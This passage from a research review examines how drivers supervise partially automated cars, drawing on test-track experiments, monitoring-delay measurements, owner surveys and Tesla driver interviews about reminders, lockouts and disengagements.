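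After the conflict, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust crashed, which shows that the object was avoidable. However, drivers already knew the outcome when they gave these ratings. Those who hit the garbage bag without steering may have explained it as trust, and those who swerved in time may have remembered being suspicious.

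The timing of the drivers' reactions is better evidence because it does not depend on memory. Pipkorn and colleagues used the video to find when each driver first showed surprise, touched the wheel and started to steer. The table gives the median time from each reaction to the car reaching the object.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
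| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later, when the car had traveled another 16 meters. Most of the difference therefore arose after they had noticed something unusual. Drivers also showed surprise two seconds earlier for the replica car than for the smaller garbage bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier, perhaps because they were waiting for the car to respond.

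Expectation doesn't explain everything, since more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About half of the drivers who crashed also said they had not noticed the object when it first came into view, even though their eyes were on the road. Some may have looked at it without perceiving it. Victor's team did not rule this out but thought misprediction more likely.

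If drivers fail to act because they think it is the car's job, a clear request to take over should help. In related experiments, the automation took full responsibility for driving until it issued such a request, and no driver crashed when the request came before the same kind of event. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza add in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* that the timing of the request matters. But a car can only ask the driver to take over for a hazard it has detected.

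### Whether a hand on the wheel helps

Pipkorn and colleagues found no benefit from the hands-on requirement in this conflict. Drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and drivers with the same training who did not have to hold it started at 1.6 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant. Moving a hand to the wheel takes little time compared with deciding to steer.

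The crash counts are too small to show whether the hands-on requirement affects crash rates. In the trained groups, 30% of drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with 23% of those without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points lower with the requirement to 29 points higher, so the requirement could still have a useful benefit. In a driving-simulator experiment with 91 people, drivers who supervised the automation with a hand on the wheel responded better to hazards than those with their hands off.

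Holding the wheel may also matter more when the car drifts sideways than when something blocks the lane, because the driver can feel the wheel turn and a small correction is enough. In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested unexpected lane drifts with 25 drivers in a prototype close to a production system. Drivers complied substantially more when ignoring the alerts had consequences. Pipkorn and colleagues report that one consequence, having to hold the wheel after ignoring eyes-on reminders, led to more successful responses to the drifts.

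That result is encouraging for escalation because the consequence improved how drivers acted in an emergency as well as how they answered alerts. But a drift is a visible mistake by the automation. A driver who feels the car leaving its lane has less reason to trust it to handle the situation than a driver whose car has braked and steered correctly for half an hour and is now approaching an object.

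Fifteen minutes into the drive, the Volvo researchers let the car drift into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers in the manual group, who did not have to hold the wheel. Six of them did not respond, and the car steered itself back 8 to 18 seconds later.

### Waiting to see what the car would do

*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), a study for NHTSA, found similar behavior in a different car, a modified Infiniti Q50. The 96 participants drove it for about 45 minutes on public roads and then on a test track in Virginia. Half received training that described the steering as highly capable, and the other half received training that stressed its limits. The description was accurate for half of the drivers in each group.

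On the track, participants drove at 40 mph while texting, watching a video or doing neither. On the seventh of 12 runs, either a safety driver in the back seat steered the car over the lane line with a second steering wheel hidden under a cover, or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a slower one. There was no alert. In 13 cases, the experimenter stepped in because the participant had not reacted after six seconds.

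Several drivers who were watching the road did not brake for the slower vehicle, and told the researchers that they wanted to "see what the car would do". ACC slowed the car in this case, but in the Volvo experiments the same decision led to a crash. Drivers cannot easily tell these situations apart, since a system such as Ford's ACC can slow reliably for moving traffic and still fail to respond to a stopped vehicle at highway speeds. Waiting also seems more reasonable to drivers each time the car slows without their help.

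Just before the surprise event, drivers whose training had praised the steering had higher odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time (odds ratio 3.1, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.4). But neither the training nor the secondary task significantly changed how long the event took to resolve. The researchers measured the time until the danger was over, which depended more on the car than on the driver when ACC did the braking, so the result doesn't show that texting is harmless.

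The Volvo and Virginia experiments had no group that faced the same hazard while driving manually, so they cannot show how much of the problem comes from automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, makes that comparison. As in the earlier experiments, the clearest delay was in acting. Drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant maneuver later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. The difference in when drivers first looked at the hazard was less consistent. It was statistically significant for a pedestrian who did not step into the road, but the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance.

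### How long an alert takes to arrive

Reminders can improve readiness only if they come before the hazard. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) measured how long drivers could be inattentive before the car responded. Researchers drove on a California toll road at 63 mph with their hands off the wheel and their eyes down, while a colleague watched the road.

| Car | What it monitored | Time before an alert |
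|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester | Face, by camera | 5 to 8 s on average |
| Tesla Model 3 (2020) | Input to the steering wheel | 37 to 39 s |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | Input to the steering wheel | Under 20 s to about 2 min |

At that speed, a car travels just over a kilometer in 38 seconds. The Volvo conflict lasted 11 seconds from the first distant view of the object to impact, so it could have begun and ended between two checks by either of the systems that monitored the wheel. A camera-based alert might have arrived in time to make a driver look up, but many of the Volvo drivers were already looking.

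The regularity of the alerts also matters. Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), in *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles*, studied how drivers respond to repeated warnings. Drivers in this setting can form an internal timer, a learned sense of when the next alert is due. An alert that always comes after 38 seconds is easier to learn than one that may come after 20 seconds or two minutes. Such a timer would produce the trend in Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study toward more first reminders and fewer escalated ones. A driver with an accurate internal timer can answer every alert promptly but cannot use it to predict when a stopped car will appear.

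Prompts can also ask drivers to think about the traffic instead of only looking at it. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) describes an experiment with conversational prompts about driving. The prompts helped drivers engage with their surroundings and take over when necessary, but had little or no effect on deeply distracted drivers, who needed them most.

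### What eyes and hands can still show

Glance data are still useful despite these results, because long looks away from the road are good evidence that a driver is unready. A driver looking at a phone cannot respond to something visible only through the windshield. In a simulator experiment with 24 people who were answering email and received no reminders, the three who took longest to look up hit an animal lying in the road. Looks at the road are much weaker evidence that a driver is ready.

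Patterns over a whole drive may reveal more than a single look. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the Volvo drivers' behavior during the half hour before the conflict, which linked three patterns to a higher risk of crashing: watching the road too little, staring too fixedly at the center of the road, and being slow to look up after a reminder. The first was the most common, occurring in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The analysis included only 21 crashes, so these patterns need testing on other drivers.

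The fixed stare is a particular problem for monitors like Ford's, which count only looks through the windshield as attentive and so rate the stare as perfect attention.

Hand position is a weaker sign than gaze that a driver is ready to act. A hand on the wheel makes a steering correction physically easier and may prevent some secondary tasks, but it does not show that the driver expects to have to steer. Touching the wheel promptly after a hands-on reminder is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the driver noticed the reminder and knew how to respond.

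### Half an hour on a track and months of ownership

One objection is that a staged conflict after 30 minutes reveals little about people who have owned a car for months. Owners have seen their systems make mistakes. The Super Cruise drivers in Boston regularly had to take over, whereas most of the Volvo participants saw no mistake before the object appeared. The Volvo participants were also company employees with a safety driver in the back seat, and some may have assumed that the test was harmless. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the manual group said they had decided not to intervene.

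The objection is correct that the 28% figure depends on the reliability of the automation, the participants and the hazard, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how often owners would crash. But the experiments show that people can watch the road, hold the wheel, know the system's limits and still wait too long to act. Owners' greater experience would prevent this delay only if it corrected the expectation that causes it.

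Drivers become more careful after the car makes a mistake, at least for a while. Russell and colleagues found that the odds of driving mostly hands-free fell by half after the surprise in Virginia. The share of time participants spent looking at the video also fell by eight percentage points, although the researchers had told them that no further surprise was planned. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall. But in the Volvo experiments, five of the 16 drivers who had seen the car drift into the next lane still hit the bag 15 minutes later, about the same rate as among the 60 drivers who had seen no drift.

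Longer everyday trials do not suggest that drivers become more careful with time. Mueller and colleagues saw hands-free driving increase over a month, as did Reagan and colleagues among their original ten Volvo drivers. Neither trial measured what the drivers expected the car to do in an emergency, so they could have driven hands-free more often because they had correctly learned what the system handles well.

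That knowledge comes mostly from common situations, such as faded lane markings, sharp curves and slow traffic. An owner may drive for years without a stationary object appearing from behind another car. Owners can therefore know their system's ordinary mistakes very well and still never have seen whether it will brake for a stopped car.

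## What drivers say about reminders and taking over

Video does not show why drivers nudge the wheel or take over, so researchers have also asked them. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, who led the month-long Tesla study, led two surveys of owners. Two researchers at Delft University of Technology analyzed interviews with Tesla drivers about why the automation ends. The answers are better evidence of what drivers believe and intend than of how often they do something.

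### What regular users say they do

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 US owners during 2021. They reached 349 by phone, using vehicle records, and the rest through an online panel. They excluded anyone who never or almost never used the automation. They gave owners a list of activities and asked which were safe and how often they typically did each with the system on and with it off.

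Each cell in the table shows the share of owners who do the activity at least sometimes with the automation on, the share who do it with the automation off, and the share who think it is safe with the automation on.

| Activity | Super Cruise (200 owners) | ProPILOT Assist (202) | Autopilot (202) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49%, 14%, 60% | 19%, 10%, 14% | 44%, 18%, 32% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 54%, 12%, 76% | 22%, 10%, 27% | 44%, 19%, 36% |
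| Taking both hands off for more than a few seconds | 44%, 5%, 52% | 15%, 8%, 8% | 40%, 14%, 29% |
| Watching videos | 5%, 4%, 17% | 9%, 4%, 5% | 20%, 8%, 16% |

More Super Cruise users thought texting was safe than did it. Among Autopilot users, more texted than thought it was safe, so at least 12% of them texted without thinking it safe. A reminder might help those drivers resist texting, but it is less likely to change the behavior of someone who sees nothing wrong with it. The share of users who said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist.

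Some of the answers are hard to believe. Six percent of Autopilot owners said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system off, so a few people probably answered carelessly. That makes the 10% who reported sleeping with Autopilot on doubtful too, but a few careless answers cannot explain a gap as large as the one for texting, 44% against 18%.

### Opinions of reminders and lockouts

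Drivers minded lockouts much more than reminders. Among those who had received reminders, 18% of Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users and 22% of Autopilot users had found them at least somewhat annoying. Among Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had experienced a lockout, 54% had been at least somewhat annoyed by it. This fits the Tesla study, in which only the escalated reminders became less frequent.

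More than half of each group also called reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers in general to pay attention. But drivers can evidently approve of reminders without changing their own habits. Mueller and colleagues asked people who had been doing something else when a reminder came whether it had changed how often they did such things. About a third of the ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot users said they now did them less, compared with only 7% of the Super Cruise users. Another 19% of the Autopilot users and 10% of each other group said they did them more.

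Only 2% to 6% of drivers who had been doing something else said they had done anything to stop the reminders so that they could carry on. Some described strapping a water bottle to the wheel, and others briefly touching the wheel to trigger the sensor. The second method is check behavior, which was far more common than 6% in the Tesla recordings. Most drivers probably don't think of nudging the wheel as a trick, because they are following the on-screen instruction.

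Many owners misunderstood lockouts. Roughly 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users had at some point been unable to turn the system back on, and about a third of that group did not claim to know why. Twenty people described events unrelated to misuse, such as when bad weather or their own steering suspended lane centering.

Others may have misunderstood why a real lockout happened. Twenty-five Super Cruise users blamed the lockout on having their hands off the wheel, which Super Cruise allows on suitable roads. Two of them had let go of the wheel to pick up food they had dropped. The camera may have reacted to them looking down, and a driver who blames the hands in such a case has no reason to look down less. But some of the 25 may have ignored a request to take the wheel, in which case they were right about the cause.

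### Steering with the car

The second survey, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), asked owners what they would do in particular situations. Between August 2023 and March 2024, the researchers recruited 1,260 regular users from an online panel, about 315 each for Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan/Infiniti. To screen out people who did not know the systems, they showed respondents a picture of the car's display and asked where to find information such as the set speed.

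Each owner watched videos filmed from a car of the same make with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup that was towing a trailer along the edge of the next lane. In the third, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane before the car passed it. After each video, owners answered the question "Remembering that [system] is in use, what would you do in this situation?" They also said how many hands they would have on the wheel.

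The Ford and Nissan systems keep steering while the driver moves the car within its lane, a design called cooperative steering. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%), and 48% less likely beside the swerving one (22% to 67%). The two groups showed no real difference on the clear road.

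Even with the swerving pickup, only about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would have no hands on the wheel. The groups differed more on steering. In the same situation, 33% of Tesla and General Motors owners said they would steer to one side of the lane, compared with 44% of Ford owners and 41% of Nissan owners.

Cooperative steering could encourage drivers to intervene earlier by making it easier. A Tesla driver who edges away from a truck has to switch lane centering back on afterward, so it makes sense to wait until the truck is clearly a problem. Mueller told IIHS that "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again." A Ford driver can move over on a slight suspicion without having to reactivate anything. That driver is also more likely to have a hand on the wheel already, which shortens the response if the truck does swerve. The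 trusting drivers on the Volvo test track were slow to act even though they noticed the hazard promptly, so a design that encourages drivers to act sooner could be valuable.

One difficulty with this explanation is that most owners of all four makes believed their system stayed on while they steered. A Tesla owner who believes this cannot be consciously avoiding the wheel to keep the automation running. Mueller and colleagues think the influence is largely implicit, so drivers may learn from repeated interruptions to leave the wheel alone without being able to say how the system works. Differences between the people who buy each make could also produce the result, although the analysis accounted for how often owners usually drove hands-free. The survey asked whether people would act but did not ask how soon.

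The beliefs of Tesla and General Motors owners suggest that even switching the steering off confuses people, though some designers defend it as a way to prevent mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about what the car is controlling.

### Why the automation ends, according to Tesla drivers

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analyzed video-call interviews with 103 Tesla users from online forums and social media groups. Most could use both Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early test version of Full Self-Driving. The questions covered whether and why users disengaged each system, and when the system disengaged itself. The participants were early adopters, and 91% were male. The paper lists reasons that came up at least five times but doesn't report how common each one was.

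| Reason | What drivers described | Does it imply active supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated trouble | Sharp curves, left turns across traffic, places where the map is wrong | Yes, if the driver is responding to the traffic in view |
| Discomfort | Jerky steering, late braking, embarrassment at the car's hesitation | Partly, because the driver notices how the car behaves |
| Passengers | A spouse or children who distrust the system | No |
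| System failure | Snow on the cameras, missing lane lines, unexplained errors | No, if the car starts the disengagement |

In the clearest examples of supervision, the driver saw something the car apparently did not detect. One driver checked behind when FSD Beta began an unnecessary lane change, saw a motorcycle approaching fast, and took over. Another braked when the car started to accelerate toward a moving train at a rural crossing. By contrast, a driver who always switched Autopilot off for one freeway corner with faulty map data was relying on memory, much like a driver who takes over for a planned exit.

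Anticipating trouble can also become routine. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study of 26 professional safety drivers who steered, braked or took over early to cope with unreliable automation. Such habits prevent accidents, but they also keep the driver from finding out whether the automation would have handled the situation. Several of the Tesla drivers acknowledged this about their own interventions.

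Discomfort as a reason for taking over is less clear evidence that the driver was supervising. A driver looking at a phone can feel the car jerk, and embarrassment usually concerns what other road users think. But some drivers turned FSD Beta off because they were tired and knew they could not watch it closely enough. Although they were not supervising at that moment, they understood what supervising requires better than someone who leaves the system on to compensate for tiredness.

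Passengers influenced when drivers used the automation. One man's wife told him to get the divorce papers if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again. Such objections may prevent some automated drives on which a second person would have been watching, but they don't show how attentive drivers were.

In the interviews, drivers also described switching off the automation by accident when responding to a reminder. They turned the wheel to prove they were holding it and turned it too far, sometimes in a curve. In a vehicle log, this would look like a driver-initiated disengagement. Other drivers switched Autopilot off on purpose before speeding past a truck, because exceeding Autopilot's maximum speed would have locked them out of it for the rest of the drive.

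### Where the accounts match the recordings

Surveys and video both show that drivers look away for longer and let go of the wheel more with automation on. Their figures for how often drivers had no hand on the wheel before taking over are also roughly similar. About a quarter of the Autopilot users in the 2021 survey who recalled a sudden intervention said they had not had a hand on the wheel beforehand. In the MIT recordings, drivers had no hand on the wheel before a third of takeovers, most of which were less dramatic than those recalled in the survey.

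The largest mismatch concerns Super Cruise. In the 2023–24 survey, 30% of General Motors owners said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, but only 9% said they would have both hands off the wheel on the clear road. The drivers filmed in Boston had both hands off most of the time. They were newly trained and had borrowed their cars, so they may have used the feature more than owners do. The owners had also just watched a video about steering, and may have described what a careful driver would do rather than what they do themselves.

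Underreporting can make the effect of automation look larger or smaller than it is. If drivers are less willing to admit texting with the automation off than with it on, their answers will overstate the difference between the two. The Utah trial found a much smaller difference in secondary tasks than the owners reported.

Drivers also describe behavior in interviews that they are unlikely to show on camera. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) quotes drivers from the same interviews who hung weights on the wheel to prevent reminders. One used a tungsten bar with Velcro, and another used a purse of pennies, adjusted so that it would not switch the automation off. These drivers were not supervising in the way the car required or responding to its alerts.

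The surveys are also aging. Ford says BlueCruise mileage rose 88% in 2025, according to Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging*, so many of today's users bought their cars after both surveys ended. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) did not focus on hands-free systems, but it covers a broader group of 3,466 drivers, including people who bought used cars or rented or borrowed one. Buyers of new cars rated their own understanding of ACC and lane centering higher than buyers of used cars did, but did no better when tested, which suggests that drivers' confidence does not reliably reflect how well they understand these functions. Most renters and borrowers whose cars had these functions used them, though few had heard anything about them from whoever provided the car.

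### How automation could make some drivers more attentive

Many drivers say they supervise the automation carefully. In Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues' *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), users of partial automation reported monitoring the car's performance most of the time, but also doing more secondary tasks than in manual driving. Some drivers who say they pay more attention with the automation on may be right, at least on certain trips.

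A system that often makes mistakes forces its driver to watch. One FSD Beta user said, "I can't look away even for a half second." Drivers could also remember being more attentive with the system on because they switch it off when they are tired. Their memory would then be accurate even if the automation did nothing to make them more attentive.

The same driver can also behave very differently with different systems. The driver numbered R068 in both interview papers described FSD Beta braking hard on an empty desert road and concluded that he or she had to be ready at any time. With Autopilot, R068 kept a weight clipped to the steering wheel most of the time to stop the reminders.
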